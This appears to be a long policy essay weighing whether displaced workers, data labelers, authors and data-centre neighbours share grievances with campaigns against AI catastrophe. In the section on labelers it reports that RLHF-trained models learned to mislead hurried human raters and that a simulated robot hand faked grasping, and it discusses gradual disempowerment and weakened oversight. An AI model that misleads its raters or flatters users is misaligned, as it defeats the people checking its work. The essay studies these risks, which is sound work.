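Fear of unemployment is far more widespread than any measured loss of jobs. In 2026 King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the British public and separate groups of young people, university students and employers. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports that 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many jobs as it destroyed. One in five members of the public and one in three university students expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest. Employers were more hopeful, and nearly half expected as many new jobs as lost ones.

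In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Two-thirds of the British respondents also favoured close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed innovation, and majorities supported guaranteed retraining and a levy on companies that replace staff with AI. Only 7% thought society would share the gains fairly. Advocates worried about catastrophe could cite the two-thirds figure as support for restraining frontier developers, but respondents who want close regulation because they fear for their jobs may be satisfied by the levy.

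### What unions and politicians are asking for

The most modest demand is for information. American law already requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The reports would give economists better data if employers told the truth.

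Unions want a say before layoffs happen. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, published AI principles that included stronger bargaining rights and a voice for workers in AI research and development. Bargaining can stop automation where a union is strong enough. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a six-year contract in 2025 that keeps fully automated machinery out of their ports.

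Another demand is that software should not be able to fire people by itself. In October 2025, Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The state enacted limits on automated firing in September 2026. These rules help a delivery driver whose app deactivates her account for no good reason, but not a worker whose human manager decides to replace her with AI.

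Other proposals concern money, traditionally for retraining and income support, which governments could fund from general taxes or a levy on automation. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in an October 2025 report, calling for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on automation and a requirement that large companies give some of their shares to employees. A related idea is for the public to own part of the AI companies. Sam Altman proposed a version of this in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with a fund that would receive shares from large companies each year and make payments to every American adult.

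### Displaced workers as claimants

Unemployment is easy to recognise as a harm, but in most of these cases the evidence that AI caused it is a statistical estimate that other economists dispute. A campaign would do best with freelancers who can show the orders they lost, or with employees whose company told them in writing that AI would take over their work. Young people who never got a job offer are the largest group, but they are also the hardest to present as individual cases.

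Tracing the injury to a frontier developer is difficult too. The developer sells a model, but the employer decides whether to use it to produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer, so workers will tend to blame their employer first. The employer's decision also depends on the type of work. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or called for judgement. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of an entry-level recruit for the more complex work, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

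Displaced workers do have one unusual piece of evidence against AI developers, who predicted the harm themselves. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nearly six in ten of the British public agreed with him in the King's College survey. Such a forecast makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, though it can't prove who caused a particular layoff.

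No other claimant group has organisations as strong as the unions, which have members, lawyers and regular income, and existed long before AI. But unions mostly represent workers whom AI has not displaced. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and young programmers and customer-service agents rarely do. Unions also disagree about AI. Construction unions welcome data centres because their members build them, and in 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI.

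Displaced workers would very likely still have demands after being paid, because severance covers only a few months and a 24-year-old expects to work for another forty years. Retraining would not end their complaint either if AI later became able to do the new job. Their claim will probably grow if the technology keeps improving, whereas the claim of people targeted by deepfakes could shrink as developers improve their filters.

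### Is job loss an early stage of catastrophe?

An AI system that replaces a clerk is doing what its developer intended. Nobody is misusing it or has lost control of it, so most job losses share no specific technical cause with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes. But some researchers fear a slower catastrophe in which job loss would be one step.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Companies replace people because AI is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to competitors. Governments then collect less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI, and eventually need fewer human officials and soldiers. The argument does not require an AI system to rebel or deceive anyone.

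Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. An employer has to pay attention to a strike that stops production, and a government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens prosperous. As institutions become less dependent on people, they have less reason to look after them, even if elections continue. Companies that gain economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Eventually, people may be unable to change the direction of their society or even secure the resources they need to live. This would count as a permanent loss of human control, although it would have no clear date.

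One objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners have a lot of political power in most democracies, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners have working relatives who also vote, and live in a state that still depends on workers. No democracy has yet operated without needing most of its population.

Oil states are the closest existing comparison, because their governments can live on resource revenue instead of taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If the comparison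 holds, institutions that are strong before people's labour loses its value may survive afterwards, and bargaining rights won now would matter more than the same rights demanded later.

Today's job losses are still a long way from this. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and total employment has grown. Personal income and payroll taxes still provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the government has a strong financial reason to want people in work. The argument would have much better evidence if that share fell steadily while the economy grew, or if strikes stopped working because employers could operate without the strikers. A graduate who can't find a job today resembles someone in the early stages of disempowerment, but she may just be unlucky in a slow labour market, and if Lambert and Schindler are right, AI may not be the cause.

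Job loss could directly weaken human oversight of AI, and this link to catastrophe does not depend on a distant future, though so far it is only a possibility. Rost and Stephany ask how companies will find experienced workers if AI does the simple tasks from which beginners used to learn. Checking an AI system's work takes experience, so a company that hires no juniors for ten years may have too few people who can tell when the system is wrong, and may then rely on other AI systems to check it.

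Many trade unionists would object to judging their members' claims by whether they support action against AI catastrophe. A worker who wants two months' notice before losing her income has a good case whether or not AI endangers humanity, and a campaign that treats her job loss as an early sign of catastrophe may neglect what she needs this year.

### Demands that slow AI and demands that share its profits

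Most of the workers' demands fall on employers and would have little effect on how anyone trains a frontier model.

| Demand | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|
| Notice and reporting of AI layoffs | Almost none |
| Bargaining over AI at work | Small, through lower sales to employers |
| A human decision before dismissal | Almost none |
| Retraining and income support | None, unless a tax on AI companies pays for it |
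| Levy on replacing staff | Small, unless it is close to the wages saved |
| Public ownership of shares | May encourage growth |
| Halt to new data centres | Slows it directly |

If an employer can replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year, a levy would have to exceed $50,000 a year to make the replacement unprofitable. Nobody proposes a retraining levy of that size. Even if employers bought less AI, developers could still use their most capable models inside their own companies.

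Halting data centre construction would slow AI development most, since developers need data centres to train larger models. Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, partly because of what AI might do to workers. This is the clearest case of fear for jobs leading a prominent politician to demand something that would slow frontier AI. But a moratorium is one of the hardest demands to win, and a government could more easily substitute retraining.

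Bargaining rights could matter more if they covered AI developers' own staff. AI research is the most dangerous job to automate, because a company that lets AI systems design their successors may end up with models that no employee understands. Researchers with a contractual right to review this kind of automation could slow it. They are well paid and mostly not in unions, so people who talk about displaced workers are unlikely to have them in mind.

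Public ownership has the opposite problem. If a fund owns a share *s* of companies worth *V*, pays out a fraction *r* of its holdings each year and divides the money among *N* people, each person receives

$$\frac{s \times V \times r}{N}$$

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 4% annual payout on a tenth of it would give each of the roughly 270 million American adults about $15 a year. To pay each of them $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth nearly seventy times as much. People who had lost their wages and depended on this money would have a strong reason to want AI companies to grow as fast as possible, and to vote against anyone who proposed slowing them down.

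The 1998 tobacco settlement, for example, gave 46 American states annual payments that rose and fell with cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, and the company warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, although many of their states had sued the company a few years earlier.

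Shares can also carry votes, which a public fund could use to demand safety tests or a slower release. The fund would be more likely to do so if the people casting its votes did not depend on the dividends.

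## Data labelers and artists whose work trains the models

Data labelers and artists helped to make AI, unlike displaced workers, who object to what it does once it exists. Labelers object that developers paid them a few dollars for their labour, and artists object that developers used their work without paying them.

In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems. Four critics of the industry, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that the letter ignored harms already happening, and they listed "worker exploitation and massive data theft" first. A campaign against AI catastrophe that took up both complaints would be adopting claims that critics have already used against such campaigns.

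### What labelers do and whom they work for

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of books and web pages. People then correct it. Some labelers write good answers for it to copy. Others read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual method assumes that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability

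$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to pick either one. If one leads by two points, she picks it about 88% of the time. The developer adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Content moderators do similar work for social networks, deciding which posts break the rules, and some outsourcing firms supply both labelers and moderators.

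Few labelers work directly for a developer. A map described by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre traces data work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. A moderators' union and a Swiss nonprofit made the map because the companies prefer not to discuss the arrangement. Workers' contracts often forbid them to discuss it too.

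### Pay and psychological injury

TIME published the first detailed account of this work for OpenAI in January 2023. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, to label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said its fee also covered supervisors, offices and benefits. Workers said they read up to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Sama's Facebook moderators earned about the same, $2.20 an hour, according to CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*.

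Little evidence suggests that pay has improved. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan labelers often earn a few dollars a day. In the United States, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year.

Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job pretending to be a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and could no longer have sex with his wife. The best-known figures on psychological harm come from Facebook moderators. In 2024, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital assessed 144 former moderators who had worked on Facebook content for Sama, and classed 81% as having severe PTSD. All 144 were claimants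 in a lawsuit who had volunteered to be assessed, so the percentage can't be applied to moderators in general, but more than a hundred of them received a medical diagnosis.

There is less evidence about labelers. For its 2025 report *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, the labour-rights group Equidem interviewed 113 labelers and moderators in four countries and recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. Interviews like these can't measure how common the harm is or separate the effects of disturbing material from those of insecure work. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, has worked in the field for eight years. She began organising partly because court cases had drawn attention to moderators while labelers, who are more numerous, stayed unknown (reamby, 2026, *Joan Kinyua on the Architecture of Invisibility in the AI Economy*).

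### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022 over working conditions and what he says was retaliation for organising a union. A larger group sued in March 2023. They accuse the companies of unfair dismissal, human trafficking and causing psychological harm, and say Meta told Sama's replacement not to hire them. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the group has about 185 members and is seeking $1.6 billion.

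Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. At an early stage, a judge disagreed and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Meta's software, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead in Kenya. The "true employer" ruling is the most useful so far for anyone trying to hold a developer responsible, because it was based on who controlled the work rather than who signed the contract.

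The moderators have not yet won any of their main claims. A judge postponed rulings in both cases in February 2026. The larger case was back in court on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) stresses that the allegations are still unproven. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

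Kenya's politicians have sided with the client companies. President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in December 2024 that he had changed the law so that nobody could take them to court again. The amendments parliament approved in August 2026 did not protect Sama, but they make the outsourcing firm liable for its workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. This in effect frees Meta and every other foreign client from liability, according to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026).

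Labelers can also lose their jobs when a client leaves. In February 2026, Swedish newspapers reported that Kenyan annotators were watching footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed people undressing at home. Meta later ended its contracts with Sama, and more than 1,100 people in Nairobi lost their jobs, according to Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*. Nobody has shown that Meta left because of the leak, but a worker told PressAfrik, for *IA au Kenya*, that some colleagues blamed those who had talked to the press. A campaign that asks labelers to speak publicly should expect them to consider this risk.

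### American lawsuits and better-paid labelers

In January 2025, six contractors sued Scale AI, a large American labeling company, in federal court in California. They said it had made them write and rate prompts about suicide, child abuse and violence without proper support, and that they had developed depression and PTSD. Plaintiffs in other suits accuse Scale and its rival Surge AI of classifying employees as independent contractors to avoid paying them what the law requires. These claims are more closely connected to a frontier developer than most, since Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 for about $14 billion.

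Developers increasingly want labelers with expertise the model lacks. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire ten times as many specialists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and grade difficult questions, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. A physician earning that much is hard to portray as exploited. She may object that she is training her replacement, but that is a claim about displacement. If this trend continues, there will still be many low-paid labelers in Nairobi, but the most advanced models will depend on them less.

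### Badly paid ratings and badly behaved models

Labelers' working conditions are directly connected to the risk of catastrophe because they affect what models learn. A labeler who is paid by the task and timed by an algorithm has a reason to choose the answer that looks right at a glance, and a model trained on her choices learns to give answers that look right, whether or not they are. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

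*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in text. The researchers gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. After ordinary training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24% on questions about long passages and 18% on programming problems. The same kind of error led to the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, though the ratings came from users instead of paid labelers. People fear this error in more capable systems.

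Better working conditions could make models somewhat safer. A labeler with an hourly wage and enough time would catch more mistakes, and providing both would cost little compared with AI chips. But even then she couldn't catch mistakes in work she doesn't understand, and the systems people fear most would do that kind of work.

The contract between OpenAI and Sama also suggests a conflict between the interests of the labelers and those of people who fear misuse. The labelers were reading descriptions of abuse so that ChatGPT would not produce them, and this safety measure caused their injuries. People who fear misuse want developers to screen more dangerous material, which someone has to look at. An honest campaign would have to argue that the company should have protected the people who did its safety work, rather than that it neglected safety.

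In June 2026 a coalition of African labour groups, including the Data Labelers Association, took 11 demands to the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) lists demands including employee status, full pay for all hours worked, protection from unexplained account closures, and courts in the country where the work takes place. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, wants compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms. Neither the listed demands nor the Oversight Lab's would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

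The association's campaign against non-disclosure agreements is more promising. Labelers see what developers are teaching their models, sometimes months before the public does. If they could report what they see without being sued, regulators would have thousands more witnesses. But developers could more easily offer higher pay and counselling instead, and most labelers would probably be glad to accept.

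### The copyright claim

Authors and artists object that developers used their work without asking, not that developers underpaid them. Copyright gives an author control over copying, and training a model involves making copies. American law excuses some unauthorised copying as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use (including whether it transforms the original into something new), the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

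In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and compared it to a person who reads books and later writes something different. He also had no objection to Anthropic buying paper books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library whether or not it meant to train on them, and Alsup held that this was not fair use.

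The authors therefore had a strong case about the downloads but had lost the one about AI. Courts can award from $750 for each infringed work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 books the settlement covered, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which a new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved on 20 July 2026. After lawyers' fees of $101.6 million, that is about $2,900 a book, which authors share with their publishers. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books.

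Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had also used pirated books, and Chhabria ruled in its favor only because the 13 authors had offered no useful evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it never repeats a sentence from the originals. Alsup had rejected this theory, known as market dilution, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competitors.

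Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain over Stable Diffusion but dropped its main claim during the trial because it couldn't show that any training had happened in the country. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy, since its weights don't store the photographs, and Getty won only a narrow point about its watermarks. A week later a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a case about OpenAI and song lyrics, holding that a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it.

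### Newspapers and film studios

The most important American ruling may come in the New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which the Times filed in December 2023 and other publishers have since joined. Together the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, and as of 2 November 2026 the judge had not yet decided whether he could settle the fair-use question without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

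OpenAI says its expert found only 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which cites the company's brief. But a reader who gets a good enough summary from ChatGPT has no need to visit the newspaper, even if the summary copies none of its wording. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that Microsoft's own data showed its chatbot sent 83% to 93% fewer clicks to two of the newspapers than its search engine did. The US Justice Department took OpenAI's side in September, arguing that the public benefits far outweigh any competitive harm.

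In a case at an earlier stage, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an image generator, over pictures of their characters. Clough (2026) reports in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* that on 23 November 2026 the judge signalled he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe copyright. Midjourney is not a frontier developer, and the studios are hard to present as victims. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for a video generator six months after it sued Midjourney.

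### What the Hollywood strikes won

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118. Under the writers' contract, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work, make writers use AI, or give writers AI-generated material without telling them. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Both unions won their members more control over AI at work than most employees have.

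The contracts that ended the writers' and actors' strikes bind the studios, not the companies that train models. The writers only reserved the right to argue later that training on their scripts was unlawful, and the actors did not get a ban on training. After the strikes, OpenAI could still have trained its next model the same way as before. The strikes show that people will give up months of income over AI, and that organised workers can get terms from an employer who needs them. Authors have no such power over Anthropic because it already had their books.

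### How the two groups compare

| Test | Labelers and moderators | Authors and artists |
|---|---|---|
| Visible injury | Clear where there is a diagnosis, less so for low pay | Copying is often easy to prove, lost income is not |
| Traceable to a frontier developer | Yes, but through contractors | Directly, for most books and news |
| Organised voice | New and short of money | Long-established guilds, rich publishers and studios |
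| Demands after payment | Safe conditions and secure work | None for some, control over future training for others |
| Shared cause | Partial, through hurried ratings | Weak |
| Overlapping remedy | The right to speak about the work | Outside inspection of training data |

The groups need different things from an ally. Authors have money, lawyers and famous colleagues, and some dislike AI enough to want the whole industry stopped. Labelers need the industry to continue because it pays them. A campaign to halt frontier training would appeal to many illustrators but alarm many labelers in Nairobi.

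Labelers are also less independent, though they are not controlled by anyone worried about catastrophe. Data Workers United, a global network that held its first meeting in late November 2026, depends on a philanthropic fund connected to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) names its two supporting organisations as Superrr, a Berlin nonprofit, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Given Gebru's reply to the 2023 letter, people who talk about extinction may get a cool reception unless they first help with something the workers want.

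### Consent to copying and consent to risk

A tempting argument connects the artists' complaint to the fear of AI catastrophe through consent. On this view, a company wrongs a novelist in the same way when it copies her book without asking her and when it exposes her, also without asking, to whatever a superhuman AI might do.

The comparison describes developers' behaviour well. In both cases a company decides that its project is too valuable to wait for permission, and its defenders then say that stopping would do the country too much harm. The emails unsealed in the Times case offer some evidence of this. Digiday reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. A legislator who reads that may find it easier to believe that a developer could foresee a much larger harm and carry on anyway. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit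 groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that nonprofits sued the five developers in November 2026 to stop work on the most advanced models. Their suit also relies on the companies' own words, quoting their leaders' warnings about the destruction of civilisation.

The argument is much weaker as a claim about what is owed. An author can license her own book even if her neighbour refuses to license his, but she can't accept the risk of an AI catastrophe for herself alone, because everyone shares it. If everyone had to consent, any one person could stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped power stations and aircraft. Societies usually deal with shared risks through laws, so "without consent" here has to mean without public permission. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by actors and musicians as well as AI researchers, called for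 this permission by demanding "strong public buy-in" before superintelligence is developed.

Copying also differs from catastrophe in whether payment can make up for it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that we forbid some wrongs outright, rather than allowing them if the victims are compensated, because people would still fear certain injuries, such as a broken arm, even if they knew they would be paid. Most authors don't fear copying in that way, and many would be content with a fair price. No payment could make up for a catastrophe, which might leave nobody alive to receive it.

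Copyright law also permits some uses without consent. Parodists and critics rely on fair use, and Alsup thought Anthropic could too. If a higher court agrees with him, a campaign that has treated unlicensed training and the risk of catastrophe as the same wrong will find it harder to explain why the risk still matters. And a model trained entirely on licensed books would be just as dangerous. The consent argument can bring artists and safety campaigners together, but it doesn't pass the shared-cause test.

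### Whether licensing would slow developers

If courts required licences, training would cost more, and some people hope this would slow it down. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year deal with an AI company at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author. At that price, half a million books would cost $2.5 billion. OpenAI could have paid that with about 6% of the funding round of up to $40 billion it announced in March 2025, but a university laboratory or a new company could not have paid it.

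A flat price per book would therefore mostly protect the companies already at the frontier. Having fewer developers would help safety by reducing racing and leaving fewer companies to inspect. But it would also give the remaining companies more power and leave fewer independent researchers able to check their claims. Developers could also move training to countries like Japan and Singapore, which allow much of this copying without permission. Getty's experience in Britain shows how hard it is to sue over training done abroad.

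Chhabria didn't expect licensing to stop AI companies. He wrote that if they need the books as much as they say, they will find a way to pay for them. Damages for past infringement are a greater threat, since at $150,000 a book they could exceed what a developer owns. When Anthropic appealed, it said the size of the class action put it under enormous pressure to settle. But that threat came from pirated files, and a developer can avoid it next time by buying the books.

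### What a settlement leaves in place

In the same week of September 2025 that its lawyers filed the $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion. Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* notes that the company has to destroy the pirated files. It keeps the models. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, welcomed the approval and repeated that training on books is fair use, "which remains the law today". That overstates the authority of a single district judge, but because of the settlement, no appeal court will review his ruling. For a campaign to restrain AI development, this outcome was arguably worse than no lawsuit, because Anthropic got a favourable ruling on training and could afford the settlement.

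Some 350 authors opted out of the settlement, which Bartz called "an important first step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Several of them have filed their own suits, and music publishers are seeking $3 billion from Anthropic over songs. The grievance therefore remains after the largest copyright settlement in American history, but mostly as a demand for more money. No court has yet given the authors who object to training at any price what they want.

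The litigation may still help by showing how outsiders can inspect training data, which AI companies usually treat as a trade secret. In September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train five generations of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If outsiders can examine training data for copyrighted characters such as Darth Vader, a government could arrange for them to examine it for instructions on making pathogens. Without such access, nobody outside a company can confirm that it has filtered dangerous science out of an open model's training data.

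## Data-centre neighbours and people affected by unauthorised AI agents

People who live near data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, have held up construction dozens of times, whereas no author or labeler has yet stopped a frontier developer from training a model. These neighbours are by far the largest claimant group, and in November 2026 they won almost every local vote on data centres. But most of them object to power bills, water use and lost farmland, which have little to do with AI catastrophe.

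AI agents targeted few people and organisations without permission in 2026, and those targeted lost little, but what happened to them is directly relevant to loss of control.

### How large the opposition is

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition across the United States, produces the most widely quoted counts. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) lists 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the spring, according to Fortune (2026).

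These totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, so developers may still spend much of the money. Data Center Watch belongs to the company 10a Labs and sells its project-level data, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check.

Polls show that most Americans don't want a data centre nearby, though the size of the majority varies. Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), written for the polling firm Gallup, reported that seven in ten oppose one in their local area, and nearly half are strongly opposed. Thubron's *70% of Americans don't want AI data centers near their home* notes that only 53% object to a nuclear power plant. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) includes an August poll of 2,045 registered voters that put opposition at 75%. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late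 November, gives a much lower figure, perhaps because pollsters word the question differently.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count up to 47 measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the results as bans and halts, but many of the measures are milder. Some apply only to sites that need more than 25 megawatts of power, and others last 180 days. Voters cast only 265,967 votes on all the measures together, 77% of them for restrictions, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues' *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*.

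State politics may matter more. Democrats who campaigned partly on a pause in construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI and data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about AI itself.

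Few people say they know much about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), and only 8% of the Americans who oppose them live near one, according to a survey reported by Fortune (2026). Most opponents therefore fear a harm they have not yet suffered, as do advocates who worry about AI catastrophe. Unlike those advocates, however, they can visit an existing example of what they fear.

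### Bills, water, noise and land

Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of resources, mainly water and energy. Others mentioned quality of life, costs and pollution, and some said they disliked or feared AI.

The evidence is best for electricity costs, at least in one region. PJM runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., and pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of these payments for 2025–26 to data centres, including some not yet built. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

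*70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an extreme case, a rise of up to 267% in wholesale electricity prices. Bloomberg found this rise in 2025 by comparing prices near clusters of data centres with prices five years earlier. Wholesale power makes up only part of a household bill. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand for power grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. Both findings can be true, since a new customer helps keep prices down when the grid has spare capacity and raises them when it doesn't.

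Water is mostly a local problem. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public water systems supply. A single site can still strain a small system. Thubron describes a data centre under construction in Fayette County, Georgia, that took 29 million gallons without receiving a bill while residents complained of low water pressure. That would supply about 265 households for a year at 300 gallons a day each. Because the site was unfinished, the case is weak evidence of how much water a finished data centre uses.

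Anyone with a sound meter can check a complaint about noise at the property line. Some residents also say that sound too low to hear is making them ill, but this remains an allegation. The loss of farmland is obvious without measurement, but whether it is wrong depends on how people think the land should be used.

### Whether blocking a site slows frontier development

A developer that loses one site can look for another. Tom's Hardware notes that some developers already choose rural land outside town boundaries, where no town council can refuse them. Analysts cited by Free Press Journal think projects may shift to other states. S&P Global reports a forecast that, despite the opposition, data centres' demand for power from American utilities would grow by 28% in 2026.

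A rough calculation shows how much a permanent loss would matter. If capacity grows by a fraction *g* each year and opponents remove a fraction *f* of it for good, they set the industry back by

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 28% growth, losing a tenth of all capacity costs the industry about five months. If developers rebuild half of that elsewhere, the delay falls to two and a half months.

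A statewide moratorium could do more. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate halt to approvals and construction. If the halt removed a quarter of each year's national growth and no construction moved to other states, national capacity would take about 3.6 years to double instead of 2.8. But some construction would move, and state laws often protect projects that already have approval.

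Local bans would probably affect frontier models less than the industry as a whole. Most data centres also serve ordinary websites, streaming and business software. When space is scarce, frontier developers can outbid most other customers because they are among the richest. National Law Review notes that sites with approval and power are already becoming more valuable. The bans may therefore hurt a university or a small company more than OpenAI.

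Developers could also build abroad. OpenAI announced a large site in Abu Dhabi in 2025. A campaign for government inspection of frontier training would gain nothing if the computers moved to a country less willing to inspect them.

### What it would cost to win the neighbours over

The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026 were worth about $1.7 billion on average. Paying $1,000 a year to each of 10,000 nearby households for ten years would cost $100 million, which is less than 6% of the average project's value and which a developer in a hurry might consider cheap.

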